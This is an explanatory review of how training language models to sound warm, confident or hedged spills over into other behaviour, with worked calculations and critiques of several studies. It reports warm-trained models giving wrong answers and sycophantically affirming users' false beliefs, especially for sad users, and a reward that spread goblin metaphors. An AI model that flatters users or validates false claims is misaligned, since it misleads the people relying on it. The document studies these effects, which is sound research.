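# Side effects of training a language model on a single style instruction

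## What it means to distil a style instruction, and how a side effect is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. The distribution depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and on the prompt, which is the text the model is given before it starts to write. A developer who wants friendlier answers can change either. The easier way is to add "be warm" to the system prompt, a block of text that comes before every conversation. The other way is to train the model further until it answers warmly without that instruction.

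A style instruction, such as "be warm", "sound confident" or "elaborate", tells a model how to answer without specifying what it should say. A developer who trains one into the weights wants only the style to change. The model should still give the same facts, express the same doubts about shaky claims and decline the same requests. A side effect, or spillover, is any change in a behaviour that the training did not target.

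### Three routes into the weights

Developers can train a model to "be warm" in three main ways. All are forms of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

In context distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, answers with "be warm" in its prompt, and another copy, the student, is trained to give the same answers without that instruction. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that, unlike in ordinary distillation, where a small model imitates a large one, the teacher and student start with identical weights, so only the difference in their prompts drives the training. This makes it a very clean way to study the effect of a single instruction.

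Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on rewritten responses starts from existing conversations. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 model responses. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response more warmly while keeping its exact meaning and factual accuracy, checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, and then trained five models to reproduce the warm versions. Four of the five were models other than GPT-4o, so they were imitating another model's prose as well as its warmth.

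Reinforcement learning needs no example answers to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge (usually another language model) scores each for warmth, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used this method for 24 traits, including agreeableness, with eight responses to each of ten prompts per step and at most 15 steps. This method leaves the most room for unintended effects, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge scores agreement as warmth, the model learns to agree. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for a "Nerdy" ChatGPT personality that favoured metaphors about goblins, which then appeared in answers even when users had not selected that personality.

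The routes can also be combined. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a larger teacher model a persona in its system prompt and trained smaller models to prefer the teacher's answers to those they gave without the persona.

### The objective, with numbers

Write $c$ for the instruction, $x$ for the user's message and $y$ for a response of $N$ tokens, with $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before position $t$. $V$ is the vocabulary and $v$ any token in it. The teacher $p_0$ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed. The student $p_\theta$ is the copy in training, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

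$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\;\sum_{v\in V} p_0(v\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_0(v\mid c,x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero if the two give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. The outer sum averages it over the response. $c$ appears only on the teacher's side. The formula goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), and the token-by-token average follows *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025).

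Suppose a user complains that their bread did not rise, and the reply can start with only two tokens, "Oh" and "The". The teacher, with "be warm" in its prompt, gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The untrained student, without the instruction, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36. After some training, the student gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence drops to 0.09. It reaches zero when the student gives 0.8 and 0.2, because the student then opens as warmly as the teacher without needing the instruction.

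The diagnosis comes later in the reply, where the candidate tokens are "yeast" and "oven". If the instruction leaves the teacher's probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, and the student's are the same, the divergence is zero and this position contributes nothing to the training update. But suppose "be warm" shifts the teacher to 0.6 and 0.4, perhaps because blaming the oven is kinder to the baker. The divergence is now about 0.02, and training will shift the student's diagnosis along with its greeting. The formula treats tokens of manner and substance alike, so a student can inherit a side effect that the instruction already produced in the teacher, separate from any new one caused by changing the weights. Testing the original model with the instruction in its prompt helps to distinguish the two.

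Many developers skip the full distributions and train only on the text the teacher writes. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Prompt Distillation*, the teacher answers queries with the prompt, and the student trains to predict those answers without it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "Oh" and the student gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, and this one example pushes the student's probability for "Oh" towards 1, past the teacher's 0.8. These pushes average out over enough samples, but Kujanpää and colleagues argue that in the meantime they disturb the student even where it already agreed with the teacher, and so make it forget more of what it knew. If they are right, some of the changes in a model after SFT are unrelated to the style.

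### Whose text the student trains on

The recipe just described is called off-policy training because the teacher writes $y$. Its weakness is that the student learns to continue text that a warm writer began, but in use it must continue its own. In on-policy training, the student writes the response without the instruction, and the teacher, which has the instruction, supplies the target probabilities at each position. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games reach positions a novice rarely meets, and on-policy training to having a teacher grade each of one's own moves.

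*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy text with a reversed divergence, which weights the sum by the student's probabilities. For the opening of the bread reply, the reversed divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.15. Both forms are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. When it cannot, the original form penalises the student most for missing things the teacher might write, while the reversed form penalises it most for writing things the teacher would not.

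The choice between on-policy and off-policy distillation seems to matter for side effects. Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for safety classification into a small Qwen model, then tested it on unrelated medical questions. The on-policy student kept roughly its initial accuracy, while the off-policy student ended about four points lower. However, the prompt specified a task rather than a style. The two methods also differed in both the source of the training text and the direction of the divergence, so it is unclear which difference preserved the on-policy student's accuracy.

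### Why developers do it

Distilling a prompt was originally a way to save computation and the limited space a model has for text. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used it on a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Fine-tuning on the conversations directly would have taught the model something different. For example, a model predicts 64 next when its prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, but fine-tuning it on that list would not make it predict 64 without those numbers in its prompt. Likewise, fine-tuning on the words "be warm" would mostly teach a model to write "be warm". Snell and colleagues extended distillation to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and in one experiment their student needed about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher to answer.

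Recent work is largely about long task prompts too. *When Context Returns* (2026), for instance, distils optimised system prompts into the same models that served as teachers. Distilling a two-word instruction saves almost nothing, so the reason to do it is more likely durability. Maiya and colleagues trained 11 personas, from sarcastic to loving, into three open-weight models and found that these personas withstood attempts to break character better than ones set by a system prompt. They call this "character training" a critical part of how the industry finishes training its models, though the companies do not publish the full details.

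### Can manner and substance come apart?

There are decent reasons to expect that training can change a model's style without changing its content. Most facts can be reworded without being altered, and a rewriter can check that they were preserved. Where an instruction doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, distillation doesn't directly train the student to change its own. Maiya and colleagues asked versions of one Llama model, each with a different persona, where to buy steroids. By their reading, every version refused in its own voice. Scores on common benchmarks of general ability hardly changed. They describe this as a change of "manner over content".

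The case against starts from the text models learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. If warm wording and accommodating behaviour occur together in human writing, a model that learns more of one may produce more of the other, even when every training example is accurate. The earliest context-distillation work contained a hint of a similar effect, though a beneficial one. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt of Askell and colleagues showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet models with that prompt did better on tests of harmlessness. The prompt contained much more than a tone of voice, so this result is suggestive at most.

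### What gets measured

Accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the remainder. Ibrahim and colleagues used up to 500 questions from each of four sets, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Refusals were left out of the count, except on the conspiracy questions, where they counted as correct. Leaving refusals out is reasonable, but a model that declines its hardest questions can then score higher without answering any more questions correctly.

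Honesty is harder to measure, because a model can be wrong without misrepresenting anything. Askell and colleagues want a model to give accurate information, be candid about its own abilities, and be calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration at least yields a number. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points (pp). Askell and colleagues' honesty test, as they acknowledge, mixes accuracy with a preference for humble phrasing, so a change in tone alone could shift the score.

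Hedging means expressing uncertainty in words. Hunter and colleagues have a judge model rate from 0 to 100 how confidently a response states its position relative to the evidence, with hedging at one end and overconfidence at the other. Less hedging is fine in a model that is usually right, but it is a fault when the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is easiest to measure by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is London"), and subtracting the first error rate from the second. Suppose the original model errs on 20% of plain questions and 30% of those with a false belief, and the warm model on 29% and 47%. Sycophancy has then risen from 10 to 18 percentage points, an increase of 8. Comparing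 only the error rates with a false belief, 30% and 47%, would give an increase of 17 points, but 9 of those reflect the warm model's higher error rate on plain questions.

The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. It needs to be reported separately for harmful and harmless requests, because declining fewer harmful requests is a loss of safety, while declining fewer harmless ones is usually an improvement. A pooled rate can hide both changes. Despite its name, the "harm-refusal" scale of Hunter and colleagues gives a high score when the model complies.

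A judge may score an answer higher just because it sounds warm or confident. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their judge with human annotations on 470 responses. Making that comparison separately for each style would be better still.

### Why the original model is not enough of a comparison

If a warm model makes more errors than the model it came from, the cause may be the warmth, or it may be fine-tuning in any style. To find out, a researcher trains a matched control, which is the same original model trained in the same way on the same conversations, but without the style or with its opposite. Here are three invented outcomes, with error rates in per cent and a control trained on "cold" rewrites.

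| Outcome | Original | Warm | Cold control | Warm minus original | Warm minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 29 | 20 | +9 pp | +9 pp |
| B | 20 | 29 | 28 | +9 pp | +1 pp |
| C | 20 | 21 | 12 | +1 pp | +9 pp |

A and B look identical if the warm model is compared only with the original. But in B the cold model got nearly as much worse as the warm one, so most of the damage probably came from the training and very little from the warmth. Comparing the warm model only with the cold control makes A and C look identical, although in C the warm model is barely worse than the original. C is also ambiguous, because the conversations may have taught both models something and warmth cancelled the gain, or a cold style may itself improve accuracy. Another control, trained on the same responses without rewriting, would help to decide. An error rate near 12% would suggest that the conversations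 improved accuracy, and one near 20% would suggest that the coldness did.

In practice, controls are less closely matched. Ibrahim and colleagues used cold responses that were direct and concise as well as unemotional, so their comparison varies more than warmth. They also had to use a different learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o to keep training stable. Hunter and colleagues instead trained models on data designed to bring out no particular trait, which gives an estimate of drift, the part of spillover that appears whatever trait is trained. The control and the styled model should also have the same teacher, because a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from text that does not show them, an effect called subliminal learning.

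## Warmth: friendlier models that make more errors and agree more

Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that all five models they trained to sound warmer also became less accurate. The size of the drop, and whether warmth itself caused it, are harder to determine.

Training on rewritten answers is in one respect a stricter test than distilling from a teacher told to "be warm", because that instruction may already have made the teacher less accurate. If GPT-4o kept the content of each answer, its rewriting added no factual mistakes for the students to copy, and any new errors came from the training itself.

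### Making five models warmer

The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 exchanges that ChatGPT users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six categories: refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else. They did this to avoid training a model that was warm only in creative writing, for example, or that lost the ability to refuse. The sample contained 1,617 conversations, with 3,667 responses for GPT-4o to rewrite.

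*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting prompt. The prompt required GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", express empathy, say "we", offer reassurance, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o also had to preserve every factual detail, add little length, and leave code and equations unchanged.

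The five trained models were Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. All date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger models. The researchers trained each model for up to ten passes through the data, or epochs, and saved copies along the way. They scored warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2, a small older model, to estimate how much more likely a text is after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply over the first two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the copies from epoch 2. Further training would have added little warmth and tends to damage a model.

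The score is questionable. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared it with people's judgements of which of two responses was more empathetic. It agreed with them 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. But human raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study found the trained models' outputs warmer than the originals'. So the training probably did make the models warmer, even if the score used to choose epoch 2 measured informality as much as kindness.

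### How much accuracy fell

The four question sets were TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as queries about a relative) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation from the MASK benchmark. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

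The warm models' errors were wrong answers, not just correct ones in softer wording. The preprint's grading instructions told GPT-4o to mark a response correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and incorrect only if it endorsed the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the country "played a significant role in it". In another example, from Ibrahim and colleagues' summary for general readers, a warm model describes coughing during a heart attack as something that "can sometimes provide relief".

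The plain average of the four increases is 6.8 points. Ibrahim and colleagues more often quote 7.43, an estimate from a logistic regression, which relates the chance of an error to the training, the task and the language model. Weighting probably explains part of the difference, because the plain average counts the 125 disinformation questions as heavily as 500 medical ones, while the regression counts each response equally.

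They then added a sentence or two about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or what was at stake. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no statistically reliable difference.

In another set of prompts, the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models' error rate on these prompts was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed an emotion. Based on averages of the preprint's results for each model, most of each gap is ordinary inaccuracy rather than sycophancy.

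| Gap between warm and original error rates | No false belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 6.8 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Emotion expressed | 8.5 pp | 12.1 pp |

A false belief alone widens the gap by 1.8 points and emotion alone by 1.7. Together they widen it by 5.3 points, more than the sum of the two. In Ibrahim and colleagues' regression over all the contexts, a false belief adds 3.4 points. Sycophancy in the strict sense rose, but by much less than 11 points. For Llama-70b and Mistral-Small, a false belief with no added context did not widen the gap.

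The effect of sadness also varies by model. On questions without a false belief, sadness widened the gap from 9.7 to 20.8 points in Qwen-32b and from almost nothing to 13 points in Llama-8b, but the gap shrank in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

### Where "+10 to +30" comes from

The summary of the *Nature* article gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", but the averages above are all below 13. Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the range, which seems to describe the worse cases. The preprint's figures cover 90 combinations of model, context and belief, with increases from 0.25 points (Llama-8b on plain questions) to 27.5 (Qwen-32b, when a sad user states a false belief). About a third exceed 10 points, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small. The typical increase is about 7 points for a plain question and about 12 for an emotional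 user with a false belief.

In the press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which describes a relative increase, not a rise in percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17%, the increase is 7 percentage points, but the model makes 70% more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tasks was 60.3%, so the press release understates it. The article's summary overstates the typical increase in percentage points.

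Warm models were reported to be "about 40%" more likely to affirm false beliefs, which is also a relative increase. When the prompt contained a false belief and no other context, the average error rate rose from 23.5% to 32.1%, a 37% increase. This figure again includes questions that the warm models would have got wrong anyway.

### Four follow-up tests

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This rules out a general collapse in knowledge or reasoning for the four larger models. It doesn't show that the harm is specific to warmth, because a multiple-choice exam leaves little room for any conversational habit to affect the answers.

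They also tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. No model's refusal rate moved by more than two points, so warmth had not made the models generally compliant. The warm Llama models did refuse fewer harmless questions. The original Llama-8b declined 708 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 56, according to the preprint, and Llama-70b changed in much the same way. The researchers left refusals out of the medical scores, so they scored the warm Llamas on some questions that the originals had declined. This can't explain much of the drop in accuracy, because it affects only about 5% of medical answers in two models, and Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, which lost the most accuracy, refused slightly more medical questions after the training.

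The warm models wrote shorter answers, 734 characters on average against 877. This might have made them seem less accurate, because a grader that accepts a correct statement anywhere in the response will favour longer answers. However, including length in the regression reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

**Cold fine-tuning.** The researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with answers in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. This is evidence against fine-tuning alone being the cause of the warm models' extra errors.

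**A warmth system prompt.** Finally, they put the warmth instructions in the system prompt without changing the weights. Errors rose in some conditions, but the increases were smaller and less consistent than after training. The preprint gives figures for two models, shown here as percentage-point changes in error rate from the original.

| Model and question | Warm training | Cold training | Warm system prompt |
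|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b, plain | +4.8 | −7.1 | −4.4 |
| Llama-70b, false belief | +4.5 | −5.9 | −0.5 |
| Llama-70b, sadness and false belief | +10.2 | −4.2 | +3.7 |
| Qwen-32b, plain | +9.7 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen-32b, false belief | +13.2 | −0.1 | +9.3 |
| Qwen-32b, sadness and false belief | +27.5 | +0.2 | +10.3 |

In Qwen-32b, the warm instruction alone lowered accuracy, so changes to the weights cannot be the only cause of the loss. Llama-70b answered plain questions better with the warm prompt than without it, and got worse at them only when it was trained to be warm. A developer who tested the prompt on Llama-70b first would have been falsely reassured about the training.

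### Is warmth the cause?

The cold control is good evidence that the style of the answers mattered. Whether the part that mattered was warmth is harder to say.

The training style included validation. The researchers told GPT-4o to validate feelings, not factual claims, but a model may not learn that distinction from examples, because phrases such as "that makes complete sense" can validate both. If validating language teaches a model to agree, part of the rise in sycophancy comes from how the researchers defined warmth, and a friendly style without validation might not produce that part. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that their measures match common usage in AI development, and they call for tests under other definitions. They did not train models on empathy, informality and validation separately.

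The researchers also checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewrites against the originals. Even if all 50 were faultless, as many as 6% of the full set, some 200 responses, could plausibly have contained altered facts. This is less worrying because, according to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most facts lost in the warm rewrite would therefore be missing from the cold data too, yet the cold models did not get worse. This doesn't rule out a subtler change, such as a correction that the warm version softened and the cold version made blunt again.

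The cold style was also direct and concise, and its prompt asked for "information-focused" messages, a style well suited to answering factual questions. Llama-70b's error rate on plain questions fell by 7 points after cold training, so either the conversations taught it something or directness helped. The gap of about 12 points between its warm and cold versions therefore overstates the harm done by warmth. The cold versions of Qwen-32b and GPT-4o had error rates close to those of the original models, so for these two the gap is a better estimate of that harm.

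Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the two styles "may differ along dimensions beyond warmth alone". They reply that the direction is consistent, since warm training lowered accuracy in every model, while cold training preserved or improved it. They do not claim that every way of inducing warmth will have this effect. The change of title between versions, from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy", fits that more cautious position. They did not have a model trained on the original, unrewritten conversations.

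### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues ran that control in October 2026. They rebuilt a larger version of the ShareGPT data, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. One version of each model learned from the original ChatGPT answers and another from warm rewrites that used Ibrahim and colleagues' wording. The table shows how accuracy changed from each model's level before this training, in percentage points, on the three question sets most like the earlier study's.

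| Model | TriviaQA, unrewritten | TriviaQA, warm | TruthfulQA, unrewritten | TruthfulQA, warm | MedQA, unrewritten | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the unrewritten answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the nine pairs, the two versions are within half a point of each other. Two of the models scored a further 4 points lower on TriviaQA with warmth, but the third did better with warmth than without. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift rather than warmth, since the training data were long, casual conversations and the tests were single factual questions.

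That verdict on the earlier study is too strong. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, with one pass instead of two, and at double the learning rate used for Ibrahim and colleagues' open-weight models. Heavier training can cause more general drift. They also used only small models, and Llama-8b was the one model in the earlier study whose general ability visibly suffered and whose plain-question gap was close to zero. Their evidence alone can't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model drifts in the same way, but the cold results suggest that it does not.

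The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, whereas the models in the earlier study wrote free text. If warmth harms a model's answers mainly when it is writing a reply to someone, a multiple-choice test will miss most of the harm. In their sycophancy test, models chose between opinions after a user had stated one. This test was even less able to show an increase, because the three models already sided with the user 94 to 96% of the time before any training.

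Their other results are mixed. They trained more models on 4,803 examples of the same kinds of task as the tests, with warm answers written by GPT-4o. Most of the damage disappeared, which supports their argument about mismatched data. But honesty fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on the MASK questions, which test whether a model under pressure will assert something it has elsewhere called false. There was no neutral version of this dataset, so the drop may not be due to warmth. They also put emotional sentences around factual questions. On TriviaQA, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the untrained one lost 4. This shows little of the extra vulnerability to emotion that Ibrahim and colleagues reported, although these questions did not include a false belief.

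The two studies suggest that this sort of fine-tuning makes small models less accurate regardless of tone, while larger models, with lighter training, lose accuracy when the tone is warm and validating but not when it is cold. A control that fine-tunes Qwen-32b and Llama-70b on unrewritten data and scores their free-text answers would test this directly.

### Politeness and candour

If warmth does lower accuracy, the most likely explanation is that the models learned the link from human writing, where warm language also tends to be accommodating. For this explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues draw on politeness research, which describes how speakers avoid contradicting one another so that each feels respected.

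The results only partly support this idea. Ibrahim and colleagues write that blunt honesty is harder with a struggling friend, a powerful boss or someone whose livelihood depends on the answer. The gap did widen for sad users, who correspond to the struggling friend. But in the preprint it was 7.5 points both when the user took a superior position and when the user's career was at stake, hardly different from the 7.43 for plain questions. The prompts may partly explain this, since "Should be pretty basic" is a weak imitation of a powerful boss. The career statements were explicit, though, and they made no difference either.

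Their other proposed explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer. Raters may reward a pleasant answer over a correct one, and warmth training would then amplify a habit the model already had. Some evidence now counts against preference training as the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Zehr (2026) followed three families of open models through every major stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. This fits better with a habit learned from text. However, Zehr's finding is about sycophancy in general, and raters could still have strengthened its link with a warm tone.

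### Training warmth without losing accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues propose, but did not test, two remedies: rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which they call adaptive tone. The model answers factual, mathematical and coding questions directly, corrects a user's mistakes firmly, answers medical and safety questions professionally, and is warm only when replying to emotional or personal messages.

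The adaptive models beat the uniformly warm ones on MASK honesty in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. With only 125 questions, the smaller differences could be chance, but the larger ones could not. Sycophancy improved only slightly, with the best result taking Llama from siding with the user 96% of the time to 90%. With the ShareGPT data, all three adaptive models scored lower for empathy on counselling questions than before any training, though warmth was the intended tone for those questions. The method also mostly avoids the conflict between warmth and accuracy by switching warmth off wherever accuracy is at risk, but a user who is both upset and wrong needs warmth and correction in the same reply.

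In a small reinforcement learning experiment by Shi and colleagues, a judge model scored the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model mainly for empathy, with a smaller reward for qualities that included accuracy. The Qwen model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about 6 points. The researchers ran the experiment once, on one model. The judge had no reference answers to check against, so it could reward only what looked accurate.

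Shi and colleagues' prompting results may be more useful to a developer choosing an instruction to distil. GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA accuracy stayed at about 74% whether the prompt asked for a friendly tone or for warmth and concern. Ibrahim and colleagues' "closest friend" wording cut it to 62%, though the strict marking may have counted some paraphrased answers as wrong. Another prompt ranked accuracy above tone and told the model that warmth must never lead it to agree with a wrong claim. With that prompt, honesty on MASK rose from 12% to 66% in GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, and both models still scored slightly higher for empathy than with a plain prompt. Shi and colleagues did not train this instruction into the weights, so it is unknown whether a distilled model would still put accuracy above tone.

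## Confidence, hedging and elaboration

Confidence is harder to separate from content than warmth is, since a warm sentence can carry the same facts as a cool one. "It's definitely Canberra" and "It may be Canberra" name the same city but express different levels of certainty. A developer who trains a model to "sound confident" can therefore make it less honest even if its accuracy doesn't change. Length raises a similar problem, since an instruction to elaborate calls for more claims and an instruction to be brief leaves less room to qualify them.

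There is little direct evidence. Hunter and colleagues trained a "certainty" trait, but most other experiments used confident and hedged answers to study something else, or changed length through a reward or a prompt. For elaboration, no published experiment seems to have trained the instruction into a model and compared the result with a matched control.

### Sounding sure, being sure and being right

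Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions. The wording of each answer expresses some degree of confidence, which researchers measure by asking the model for a percentage or by having a reader rate the sentence. The model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as 0.75 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney". Finally, some share of its answers is correct.

The model answers 50 of the questions with "definitely", which readers take to mean a 90% chance of being correct, and gets 45 right. It answers the other 50 with "I think", which they take to mean a 50% chance, and gets 25 right. The table compares this model with three invented fine-tunes.

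| Model | How sure the wording sounds | Its own average probability | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% or 50% | 75% | 70% | 0 pp | 0.74 |
| Says "definitely" every time | 90% | 75% | 70% | 20 pp | 0.50 |
| Says "probably" every time | 70% | 75% | 70% | 0 pp | 0.50 |
| Says "definitely" and knows less | 90% | 88% | 60% | 30 pp | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that always says "probably" can have a perfect ECE, but its hedges don't help anyone decide which answers to check. A blanket instruction to hedge can cause this problem even if the facts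 in the answers stay the same.

The confidence a model states can also diverge from its internal probability in real models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation across individual answers was only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability. Telling the models to report their own probabilities made no significant difference. The study varied prompts and did not fine-tune the models, but it shows how easily tone alone can change the confidence a model reports.

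Hedging can also change while the factual claims stay the same. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) tested this on statistical analysis and found that the harshest negative pressure from users changed the tone but not the facts in 83 to 100% of responses, which became more defensive and included more caveats. On one type of dataset, no factual claims changed in any response.

It is difficult to measure how much confidence a phrase expresses. One reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out. Language models used as judges also read probability words as stronger than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). A judge's scores are therefore safer for comparing two fine-tunes than for deciding whether either is well calibrated.

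### Training on confident and hedged answers

One small set of experiments did train models on both styles, to test whether a skill learned in one style is available in another. The researchers chose three tasks that the models could barely do, or not do at all, before training: chess puzzles, 1,429 news questions from 2024, and a lookup puzzle. In the lookup puzzle, the model had to find two numbers in a table, subtract one from the other and look up the result in a second table. The subtraction step was not in the instructions, so the model had to learn it from examples.

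Each model learned two tasks at once in opposite styles, for example the lookup puzzle with confident answers and the news questions with hedged ones. The researchers then asked the model to do each task in the other task's style. They repeated this with bold versus plain text, and with step-by-step reasoning versus bare answers. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b, and the results here are for the larger one.

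On the news questions and the lookup puzzle, switching between confident and hedged wording, or between bold and plain text, barely hurt performance. But after learning the news questions with step-by-step reasoning, the model became increasingly worse at answering them directly, even though they hardly need reasoning.

On chess, performance dropped substantially when the model had to switch between confident and hedged wording, and even between bold and plain text. Bold type has no bearing on which move is best, so the training seems to have tied the skill to the style in which the model learned it. The drop grew after about 5,000 training steps. However, chess answers are also longer than the others, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about the effect of difficulty. In several runs, the model also reverted from the requested style to the one it had learned with that task. The researchers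 discarded results from the point where the model used the requested style less than half the time.

This design isolates style fairly well, because Claude Sonnet wrote both the confident and the hedged answers from the same correct facts. But it measured skill, not calibration. All the answers in the training data were correct, whether hedged or confident, so the data can teach a model which wording goes with which task or instruction, but not which answers to hedge.

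Other fine-tunes do teach models when to hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found that models' default hedges are poorly calibrated, and that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to hedge appropriately helped. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a similar success by Eikema and colleagues, with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Because deciding when to hedge is a matter of substance, neither result shows what training on "always hedge" would do.

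Training can also increase hedging as a side effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, before and after training on pairs of answers that a language model had rated. Across three tests, "appears to" became 2.1 times as common and "seems to" 4.1 times as common. LLaVA probably learned this phrasing because the rating model gave cautious answers higher scores.

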